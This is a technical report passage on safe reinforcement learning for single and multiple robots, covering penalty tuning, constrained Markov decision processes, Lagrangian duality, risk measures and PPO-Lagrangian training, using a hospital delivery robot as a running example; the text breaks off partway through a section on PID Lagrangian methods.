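# Safe reinforcement learning for single robots, and what carries over to several: constrained decision processes, shields and safety filters

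## What it means for a robot to learn safely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the system may do while it learns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as achieving high reward while meeting safety constraints both during training and in use.

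Safe robot learning draws on control engineering and reinforcement learning. Control engineers traditionally start from equations that describe the machine and derive guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers start from data, so their methods are adaptable but lack formal guarantees. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast in *Safe Learning in Robotics* and regard combining the two approaches as the promising direction.

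### One robot in a corridor

A wheeled robot might carry medicines along a hospital corridor. Ten times a second, its computer reads the sensors and sends a command to the wheels. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, the distance to the ward, and the positions of people and trolleys. The *action* is the command, such as braking or steering left. Each action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance because somebody may step out of a doorway. The computer also receives a *reward*, a single number, such as 10 on delivery and 0 at every other step.

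Together these make a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Much of the theory also assumes that the robot can observe this state, which real sensors rarely allow. Brunke and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating the state.

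A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. It may be a matter of probabilities, such as braking seven times in ten and steering three times in ten. Learning consists of changing the policy so that the expected *return* rises. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

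Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a delivery after 20 seconds (200 steps) adds about 8.2 to the return and a delivery after 40 seconds adds about 6.7, so discounting alone favors faster delivery.

The *value* of a state is the return the robot can expect from there if it follows its policy. The value of an action is the expected return if the robot takes that action first and then follows its policy. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state. For example, if a robot is behind a slow trolley in a state with value 7.0, and overtaking has an expected return of 7.3, then overtaking has an advantage of 0.3, and a typical learning algorithm will make it more likely. This calculation does not account for possible harm to a nurse on the far side of the trolley unless the reward function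 includes harm in some way.

### Guessing the size of a penalty

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision, but the designer has to choose its size. Suppose overtaking the trolley gains 0.3 in reward and raises the chance of a collision by one in a hundred. Ignoring discounting of the penalty, overtaking is still worthwhile unless the penalty exceeds 0.3 / 0.01 = 30. If the robot is carrying urgent blood samples and the delivery reward is 100 instead of 10, overtaking gains 3 and the penalty has to exceed 300. A penalty of 50 would therefore keep the robot behind the trolley on the first delivery but not on the second, even though the corridor, the people in it and the possible injury are the same.

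OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fee for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fee is high enough, reckless driving is the better policy.

Too large a penalty, on the other hand, can teach a robot to avoid all contact, even the contact its task requires. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot had to press a button under greatly increased collision penalties. One existing learning method, Domino, produced policies that never touched the button, and its return fell to nearly zero.

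In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that designers cannot calculate the right penalty in advance, because there is no mapping from the desired level of safety to the correct trade-off that they could check before running the algorithm. Designers therefore have to search for it, which takes a lot of computation. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports grid searches over penalty weights for a navigation task, with three million training steps for every setting. When the agent had to respect three behavioural requirements at once, none of 343 experiments produced a policy that respected them and performed well. A better-aimed search might have found one, but the number of combinations multiplies with each new requirement.

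Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the most general case against fixed penalties in *Position*, which is about deep learning at large, not robots. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets how much performance to trade for progress on the requirement, whereas the designer wanted to set the level the requirement must reach. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and it took seven full training runs to find a coefficient that landed within one percentage point of the target.

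Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the right answer. Their smallest example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, where $\sin x$ is exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the quantity to minimise becomes $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any $c$ below 1 the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. For any $c$ above 1 it is at $x = 0$, which gives up more performance than necessary. At $c = 1$ these two endpoints tie, so no value of $c$ gives $\arcsin \epsilon$. Whether this can happen in a robot's learning problem depends on which policies the designer allows, a question for the theory of cost limits.

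Even so, penalties remain common. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal among pillars, with a weight of 1.0 on progress and a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and without an extra safety term in the reward the policy collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. The final set-up lets the arm pass through the pillars but penalizes it for doing so. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a penalty that rises steeply as the arm nears an obstacle, and states that this gives no formal guarantee.

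Penalties also have good uses. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties that express a preference, such as a smoother ride. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that training went better when the robot received a small penalty each time a separate safety mechanism had to step in, although the safety still came from that mechanism.

### Three meanings of "safe"

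A designer who abandons the penalty has to state the safety requirement directly, but "safe" can mean at least three different things. Brunke and colleagues arrange them as levels. To compare them, let the robot record a *cost* $c_t$ at each step, equal to 1 if it touches a person or an object and 0 otherwise.

**Harm within a limit on average.** The expected total cost of a run must not exceed a number $d$. With $d = 0.1$, the robot may touch something once in ten deliveries on average. This allows a robot to brush the wall on every tenth delivery, or to make 99 deliveries without contact and hit ten things on the hundredth. Designers who want to distinguish these cases can instead limit a risk measure, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of runs.

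**Harm with at most a stated probability** can refer to the probability at each time step or over the whole run. Brunke and colleagues use the probability at each step. If a robot avoids contact with probability 99.9% at every step, and the steps are independent, about 18% of 20-second deliveries, each with 200 steps, would include a contact. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) therefore treats a probability over the whole run as a separate formulation, and notes that it is hard to solve directly.

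**No harm at any step.** The cost must be zero at every step of every run. This is what people usually mean when they call a machine safe. Any proof of it holds only under assumptions about what can happen in the corridor.

The chance of at least one contact in a run cannot exceed the expected number of contacts, so limiting the average to 0.01 contacts per run also ensures that no more than 1% of runs include one. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a hard problem about probabilities with an easier, more conservative one about averages. If a run ends at the first contact, the chance of a contact and the expected number are equal (again ignoring discounting).

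In principle, setting the average limit to zero would rule out harm altogether. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, caution that limits this tight may ruin the robot's performance at its task. Stricter limits normally reduce performance to some extent.

### During training or only afterwards

Each demand can apply while the robot learns, after it has finished, or in both periods. For the delivery robot the combinations come to this:

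| Demand | While the robot learns | After learning has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within a limit on average | Contacts per run, averaged over all of training, stay within the limit | Contacts per delivery average no more than the limit |
| Harm with at most a stated probability | The chance of a contact during training stays below a stated figure | The chance of a contact during a delivery stays below a stated figure |
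| No harm at any step | No contact, from the first nearly random command onwards | No contact on any delivery |

Safety during training is much harder to achieve than safety afterwards. A robot has to try overtaking to learn that it increases its reward, and at the start of training it does not know which of its commands are dangerous. At ten commands a second, three million training steps would take a physical robot about 83 hours. Ray and colleagues point out that even a penalty of exactly the right size does not solve this problem, because it shapes the final policy without limiting the harm done during training. They recommend measuring the two periods separately, using the cost of the final policy and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They concede that a training run with violent swings in cost can have the same cost rate as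 a steady one.

In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit the total cost over a run are usually designed to be safe only once learning has converged. Methods that impose a limit at every step are typically designed to be safe during training as well.

A barrier around the machine may be enough to avoid the problem for a factory arm, as OpenAI observes. A robot can also learn in simulation, or from recorded data without acting, and hurt nobody while it learns. But how well it then works depends on how closely the simulator or the recordings match the real corridor, and people are hard to simulate. Ray and colleagues expected in 2019 that this difficulty would lead to more training in the real world.

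### What each method has to know beforehand

The main families of methods differ most in what the designer must supply before learning starts. Methods that limit expected cost need only a *cost signal* from a sensor or simulator that detects harm when it occurs. Krasowski and colleagues see the main advantage of these methods as not requiring an explicit model of the robot or its surroundings. But this means the robot learns what is harmful by experiencing harm, and even after training it has no formal guarantee of safety.

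A *shield* blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. It needs a discrete model. The designer might divide the corridor into cells and list, for each cell and action, where the robot and the people could be next. A *safety filter* changes a continuous command as little as possible, and it needs equations of motion that relate commands to the robot's speed and heading. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function of the state that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region.

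A model can support a hard guarantee without being detailed. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be *conformant*, which means that it must include everything relevant to safety that the real system could do, though it may include much more. For example, a designer can represent a pedestrian as a disc that moves in any direction at up to two metres a second, without predicting where the person is going. A robot using such a model will accept no unsafe actions, but it will reject some safe ones and may wait a long time for people to pass.

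Some safety guarantees are still impossible with any model. For example, a robot cannot be guaranteed to avoid every collision, because a person can walk into its back while it is stationary. Designers therefore often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable collisions caused by others do not count as violations.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes using penalties in the reward during training and a hard filter once the robot is deployed. This is sensible when training takes place in simulation. A robot that learns among people, however, would have no hard filter while it trains, which leaves the left-hand column of the table empty.

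### Several robots

With several delivery robots in the corridor, the Markov decision process becomes a *Markov game*. All the robots share one state, which includes every robot's position. At each step every robot picks an action, and these actions together form the *joint action*, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Each robot may have its own reward, or the team may share one. With five possible commands per robot, three robots have 125 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million. *Decentralised execution* means that each robot acts on its own observations, with no central controller at run time, so it must often choose without knowing what the others are about to do. Harm now depends on the joint action. For example, two robots that enter a narrow doorway from opposite sides collide, though either could have gone through safely alone. Learning is also less stable,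 because each robot's changing policy alters the conditions under which the others learn. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe learning for several agents as a young field with many open problems, and the single-agent case as relatively well studied.

This report therefore begins with how cost limits, shields and filters work for one robot and how they have performed in tests and on hardware. It then covers which of each method's guarantees still hold when there are several robots in the corridor.

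## The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The designer states how much harm is acceptable and leaves the price of harm to the algorithm. Each cost function $C_i$ assigns a cost to every state and action, and $d_i$ is the limit on its expected total over a run. With $m$ limits the problem is

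$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{and} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_i(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, the robot's random choices and chance events in the corridor. A policy that keeps every cost within its limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. If every route carries some risk and the limit is zero, no policy is feasible, so the problem has no solution.

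Safe reinforcement learning took this model from operations research. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, though parts of the theory are older. The book is about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares seven safety requirements and builds all of them on Altman's model.

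### Two routes to the ward

Suppose the delivery robot makes a single decision per run, which is whether to take the short route or the long one. The short route gives a reward of 10 with a 0.2 chance of a collision, while the long route gives a reward of 6 with no chance of a collision. The limit is 0.1 expected collisions per run, and there is no discounting.

A deterministic policy takes the same route every time. Always taking the short route means 0.2 expected collisions, which breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy takes the long route and earns 6. If the robot instead takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected return is $6 + 4p$ and its expected number of collisions is $0.2p$. The limit allows any $p$ up to 0.5, so the best policy takes each route with probability 0.5, for an expected return of 8.

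An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, so it is the limit that makes randomising necessary. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives a two-state example in which allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole difference in value between the best policy and the worst. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ limits has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With a single cost limit, the robot has to randomise between two commands in just one state, although it must choose at random again each time it returns there.

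A hospital may still not want a robot that chooses its actions at random. According to the blog post, randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation. But the post also proves that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a tour that visits every junction exactly once. Each junction becomes a state and each street an action, and the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its starting junction. A deterministic policy that comes back to the start repeats a fixed loop, so its discounted return depends only on the length of that loop. Two limits can force the return to equal the value for a full tour, so a deterministic policy meets them only if such a tour exists.

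### A linear program over visit frequencies

Once the robot may randomise, the finite problem becomes much easier. A planner that knows all the transition probabilities can solve it as a *linear program*, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are not the action probabilities but the frequencies with which the robot visits each state and takes each action there:

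$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\big],$$

where $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The function $\rho$ is the *occupancy measure* of a policy. It counts later visits for less, just as the return counts later rewards for less, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the frequencies sum to 1. The expected return is now a weighted sum of rewards, with the frequencies as weights, and the same holds for each cost. In the notation used here, the program that the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* set out is

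$$\max_{\rho \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s,$$

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,C_i(s,a) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The equality is a conservation law, because the robot can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. Any set of frequencies that obeys this law comes from some policy, given by $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. For the two routes, the program maximises $10x + 6y$ subject to $x + y = 1$ and $0.2x \le 0.1$, with solution $x = y = 0.5$.

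The program has one unknown for every state-action pair. A corridor map with 500 positions, 8 headings and 5 commands has 20,000 unknowns, and adding one pedestrian who may stand in any of the 500 positions raises the number to ten million. The method also relies on a common discount factor. The blog post cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 result that checking feasibility becomes NP-hard when many constraints have different discount factors.

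### The price of a collision

An alternative to imposing the limit directly is to charge for collisions and look for the right price. In the two-route problem, the *Lagrangian* is the return minus a charge on the excess over the limit:

$$L(p,\lambda) = 6 + 4p - \lambda\,(0.2p - 0.1).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price of one expected collision. A policy that stays below the limit receives a refund. For a given price, $L$ is linear in $p$, so the best response is to take the short route always if $\lambda$ is below 20 and never if it is above 20. The resulting value is the *dual function*:

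$$D(\lambda) = \max_p L(p,\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10 - 0.1\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 20,\\ 6 + 0.1\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 20. \end{cases}$$

For any $\lambda \geq 0$, $D(\lambda)$ is at least as large as the best return under the limit, because the penalty never lowers a feasible policy's return. Setting $\lambda$ to 10 or 30 gives an upper bound of 9. The lowest upper bound is 8, at $\lambda = 20$. This equals the return of the coin-tossing policy, so the duality gap is zero.

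The multiplier measures how much the return rises per extra collision the limit allows. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 lets $p$ rise to 0.55 and the return to 8.2, a gain of 0.2 for an extra 0.01 collisions, or 20 per collision. If the delivery rewards were ten times larger, as for urgent blood samples, the multiplier would be 200, but the limit and the coin would stay the same.

Knowing the right penalty is still not enough to find the policy. With a penalty of $\lambda = 20$ per collision, the short route is worth $10 - 20 \times 0.2 = 6$, the same as the long one, and so is every mixture of the two. A learning algorithm with this penalty fixed could settle on the short route and cause twice the permitted number of collisions. The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every reply does equally well, but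 only the equally random reply leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. In the route problem, all the mixtures are worth the same, but only choosing between the routes with a fair coin gives exactly the permitted number of collisions.

If the designer rules out coin tossing, the dual value is still 8 but the best return is 6, which leaves a gap of 2. The cosine example of the previous section had a gap for the same reason, because it required a single value of $x$ with $\sin x \le \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the best single value gives $\cos x \approx 0.87$. Choosing between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$ with equal probability gives an expected sine of 0.5 and an expected cosine of only 0.5, which matches the value obtained with the best penalty. Allowing randomised policies closes the gap in both examples, but the gap can return for a team of robots that randomise independently of one another.

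### When the gap is zero

A finite problem with randomised policies has no duality gap, by the theory of linear programs. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved under stated conditions that the linear program and its dual have the same value when costs add up over a run. Robots have continuous positions and speeds, and Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extended the result to continuous states and actions. Their theorem requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every limit with some margin (*Slater's condition*). In the two-route problem, the long route satisfies this condition with a margin of 0.1.

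The result is not obvious, because the return is generally not a concave function of the policy. If a robot must turn left at two identical doorways, and turns left with probability $p$ at each, it succeeds with probability $p^2$. Averaging two policies state by state therefore does not average their returns. The proof avoids this difficulty by averaging visit frequencies instead:

1. Define $P(\xi)$ as the best return when the designer shifts the limits by $\xi$. If this function is concave and Slater's condition holds, a standard theorem of convex analysis gives a zero gap.
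2. Take the best policies for two different shifts, and average their occupancy measures with weights $w$ and $1-w$.
3. The set of all occupancy measures is convex, so this average belongs to some policy.
4. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. The new policy therefore earns the weighted average of the two returns and meets the weighted average of the two sets of limits, which makes $P$ concave.

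In the two-route problem, the best return for a limit $d$ is $6 + 20d$ until $d$ reaches 0.2, and 10 after that, a concave function of $d$. Without coin tossing, the best return would jump from 6 to 10 at $d = 0.2$, and this jump causes the gap of 2.

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small if the network can closely approximate any policy in every state. If the network's action probabilities differ from the policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total in each state, the occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, an error of 0.001 in each state allows a difference of 1, which is half the maximum possible. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, the bound is useful only if the network is extremely accurate. The theorem also assumes that the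 best policy can be found for each Lagrange multiplier, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no guarantee of an exact solution.

When the duality gap is zero, the constrained and penalized problems have the same value, but solving the penalized one may return a policy that breaks the limit, as the tie at $\lambda = 20$ shows. This is a reason for caution about an inference from the zero gap that *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out, that constrained learning should be no harder than ordinary learning apart from the search for the right multipliers.

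### What the average hides

The coin-tossing policy averages exactly 0.1 collisions per run. The robot takes the short route on half the runs, with a 20% chance of hitting something, and has no risk of a collision on the other half, so people who walk along the short route bear all of the risk.

The average also covers different starting points. Suppose half of all deliveries start next to the ward and involve no risk, while the other half start at the pharmacy and offer the two routes. The robot can now take the short route from the pharmacy every time, because the average risk is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which is within the limit. If the planner covered only the pharmacy deliveries, with the same limit, it would toss the coin to choose a route. Including the ward deliveries therefore doubles the risk on the pharmacy deliveries, from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the pharmacy routes are unchanged.

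*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) identifies a related problem. In ordinary planning, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the robot has reached (Bellman's principle of optimality). When limits apply to expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle. Limits that apply to each run, rather than to the average over runs, avoid this problem.

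A third weakness is that the average doesn't show the spread of costs, as with the robot that hits ten things on its hundredth delivery. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, consider two policies whose total costs follow bell curves with the same mean but different variances. For example, if the mean is 10 and the robot fails whenever its cost exceeds 15, it fails on 0.6% of runs when the standard deviation is 2 and on 20% when it is 6.

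### Stricter requirements and their price

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run has any collision. In the two-route problem a run has at most one collision, so a chance constraint of 10% allows the same coin toss as before. Tightening it to 1% reduces use of the short route to one run in twenty.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs. For a share $\alpha$ of runs, such as 5%, and a total cost $X$ with distribution function $F$, Kim and Oh define it as

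$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[X \mid X > F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big].$$

For the two bell curves above, the CVaR at 5% is about 14.1 and 22.4, so only the first policy would meet a limit of 15. Estimating the tail of a general distribution takes many samples, so Kim and Oh assume that the total cost follows a bell curve. They report that their method stayed within its CVaR limits in all experiments, which included simulated robots and a wheeled Jackal robot. The bell-curve assumption fits poorly, however, when harm is rare and comes in whole units. With the fair coin, 10% of runs end in a collision, so the worst 5% all do and the true CVaR is 1, but the bell-curve formula gives 0.72.

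*State-wise constraints* apply at every step instead of to the total cost. The strictest form keeps the cost below a threshold at each step with probability one. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy such constraints with high probability, which is slightly weaker. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a still weaker form that limits only the expected cost at each step. The coin toss would satisfy this form, because the expected cost still averages over the routes the robot might be on.

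The table gives the best policy for the two routes under each requirement.

| Requirement | Share of runs on the short route | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 expected collisions | 50% | 8 |
| At most a 1% chance of a collision | 5% | 6.2 |
| Average of the worst 5% of runs at most 0.1 collisions | 2.5% | 6.1 |
| No collision at any step | 0% | 6 |

The chance constraint and the CVaR limit make the robot take the short route less often, but whenever it takes that route, the risk of a collision is still 20%. To rule this out, the designer must limit the risk from each state the robot reaches, or forbid collisions altogether.

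Sometimes a designer can accept a little harm but wants a firm ceiling on it. *State augmentation* does this by giving the robot a budget and making the remaining budget part of the state. If $z_t$ is the budget left at step $t$ and $c_t$ the cost of that step, then

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ compensates for the discounting of later costs. A run stays within its limit exactly when the budget never becomes negative, so the limit on total cost becomes a condition to check at every step.

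Suppose the robot works shifts of ten deliveries and the hospital will accept one collision per shift. Tossing the coin before every delivery earns 80 per shift and causes one collision on average, but 26% of shifts have two or more. A robot that counts its collisions can take the short route until it hits something and the long route for the rest of the shift. It earns about 77.9 on average and never has a second collision. In this case, enforcing the limit in every shift lowers the average return by less than 3%.

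*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the budget to the state and reshapes the objective to account for the limit. The problem then obeys the usual Bellman equation, so designers can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and one policy can generalise across different limits. The constraint is only as strict as the limit chosen, and a budget of one collision per delivery would let the robot take the short route every time. The survey lists the method as safe after learning has converged, but not during training.

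### Learning when the model is unknown

So far the planner has been given the probability of a collision on each route. A robot that has to learn these probabilities needs data, and theorists measure the amount as *sample complexity*, the number of runs needed to find a good policy with high probability.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study runs of $H$ steps with $S$ states, $A$ actions and one cost limit. The robot knows the reward and cost functions but not the transition probabilities. If the final policy may fall short of the best return by $\epsilon$ and exceed the limit by $\epsilon$, their algorithm needs on the order of

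$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

runs, leaving out constants and logarithms. This matches the known lower bound for learning without any limit, so a limit with some tolerance adds almost nothing to the amount of data. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number becomes

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy stays below the limit. The difference is a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$. With a limit of 0.1 collisions the margin cannot exceed 0.1, and for a run of 200 steps the factor is at least four million. Strict limits on rare events are therefore far more expensive to learn than loose ones, at least in the worst case.

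Even the looser result is discouraging for a real robot, because the corridor map without pedestrians has 4,000 states and five commands, which makes $SAH^3$ equal to $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ before the division by $\epsilon^2$. The lower bound is of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better on every problem of this size, and practical methods have to exploit structure, such as the similarity between neighbouring positions. The algorithm also takes the margin $\zeta$ as an input, and a designer may not know its value. Liu and colleagues also bound the violations during learning, but they add up the excess over all runs before discarding negative totals, so a cautious run can cancel out a dangerous one.

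Their algorithm mixes policies from many rounds of adjusting the collision penalty, because the policy from the last round may exceed the limit. Suppose an algorithm starts with a low penalty in the two-route problem. The robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. Once the penalty passes 20, the robot switches to the long route, and the algorithm lowers the penalty again. Over many rounds, the average of these policies approaches choosing each route half the time, but each policy always takes a single route, and the last may take the short one.

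The 2020 blog post found this behaviour in a simulation of a problem with one state and two actions. When the Lagrange multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes, and it converged only when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. According to the post, nearly all papers on learning CMDPs with two speeds use the arrangement that failed. Paternain and colleagues analyse this arrangement and claim that it converges to the optimal solution. Both results can be right about the multiplier, which settles near 20 if the steps shrink, but the policy need not converge when the multiplier does.

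A hospital will install one policy, so recent theory looks for *last-iterate convergence*, a guarantee for the final policy instead of the average. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, obtain it by adding a small bonus for randomness to the return and a small quadratic term that holds the multiplier down. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best response to a price in the two-route problem is

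$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0.2\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

The probability of taking the short route now falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the multiplier $\lambda$ passes 20, so each value of $\lambda$ has a single optimal policy and the policy no longer jumps between routes. The quadratic term also makes the solution exceed the limit slightly, by $\tau\lambda$ (about $20\tau$ here), so higher accuracy requires a smaller $\tau$.

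For problems small enough to list every state, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of runs from the order of $\epsilon^{-14}$ in earlier work to $\epsilon^{-6}$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many runs, instead of about 16,000 times as many. With the mixture of policies that Liu and colleagues use, it takes four times as many. The new result also extends to large state spaces if a limited set of features describes the problem well, and the bound then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. It requires Slater's condition, a sufficiently accurate estimate of each policy's value, and a policy class that can follow the ideal updates closely. In the accompanying experiment, on an artificial problem with this linear structure, the added terms reduced the oscillation. The survey's table of algorithms lists no guarantee of optimality or safety for CPO or PPO-Lagrangian,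 the methods most often used to train neural-network policies under a cost limit.

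## Training a policy under a cost limit

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) both start with a neural network that gives nearly random commands and improve it over hundreds of rounds of trial runs. PPO-Lagrangian uses a Lagrange multiplier as the penalty weight on harm and adjusts it slightly after every round, while CPO calculates a new weight from scratch for every change to the network.

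### Adjusting the price after every round

A Lagrangian method repeats four steps:

1. The robot follows its current policy for a batch of runs.
2. The algorithm averages the total cost of these runs, which gives an estimate $\hat J_C$ of the policy's expected cost.
3. It raises the multiplier if the estimate is above the limit $d$ and lowers it if the estimate is below.
4. It changes the weights of the network so that actions with high reward and low priced cost become more likely.

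The rule for the multiplier is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I(\hat J_C - d)\big),$$

where $K_I$ is a learning rate. With $K_I = 0.01$ and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per run, a batch that averages 60 raises the multiplier by 0.35.

To update the policy, the algorithm scores each action by its reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its cost advantage. The cost advantage is the extra expected cost of taking that action instead of following the policy. In the trolley example, the robot learns to overtake while the multiplier $\lambda$ is below the break-even penalty of 30, and learns to stay behind once $\lambda$ is above it.

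The "PPO" in the name is proximal policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm that updates the policy. It takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and gives no credit for moving that ratio beyond a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. This limits how much one batch of noisy data can change the policy. A large multiplier $\lambda$ could still make the steps too large, so *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole score by $1 + \lambda$.

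The cost estimate is rough when harm is rare. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per run and the robot has a 10% chance of colliding once on each run. A batch of 30 runs has three collisions on average, but about 4% of batches have none. After such a batch, the algorithm lowers the penalty weight on collisions, although the policy is already at the limit.

### Why the cost oscillates

The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the cost limit, which control engineers call *integral control*. It rises with every batch while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then keeps pushing the cost down, well below the limit. The multiplier now starts to fall, but by the time it is low enough for the cost to stop falling, the cost is far too low. The cost then rises and overshoots the limit in the same way. Stooke and colleagues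 found oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the simulated environments they tried, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

A simple model shows where the quarter cycle comes from. Let $e$ be the excess cost and $\lambda^*$ the price at which the cost would stay constant, and suppose that each update changes the excess by $-b(\lambda - \lambda^*)$. If we treat the updates as continuous time, then

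$$\dot e = -b(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = K_I e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ddot e = -bK_I e.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring without friction. With $b = 1$ and $K_I = 0.01$, one cycle takes about 63 updates, and the cost is above the limit for half of them. Real training has some damping, which depends on the curvature of the return and the cost as functions of the network's weights.

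A higher learning rate makes the swings faster and smaller. In the model, if the multiplier starts at zero and the cost starts at the limit, the swings have size $\lambda^*\sqrt{b/K_I}$, so a learning rate 100 times higher makes them ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues saw the same trend with Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. But a learning rate of 0.1 also reduced the return, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot had less chance to learn its task.

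Their remedy is a *PID controller*, a standard device in control engineering that adds two terms to the integral one:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big),$$

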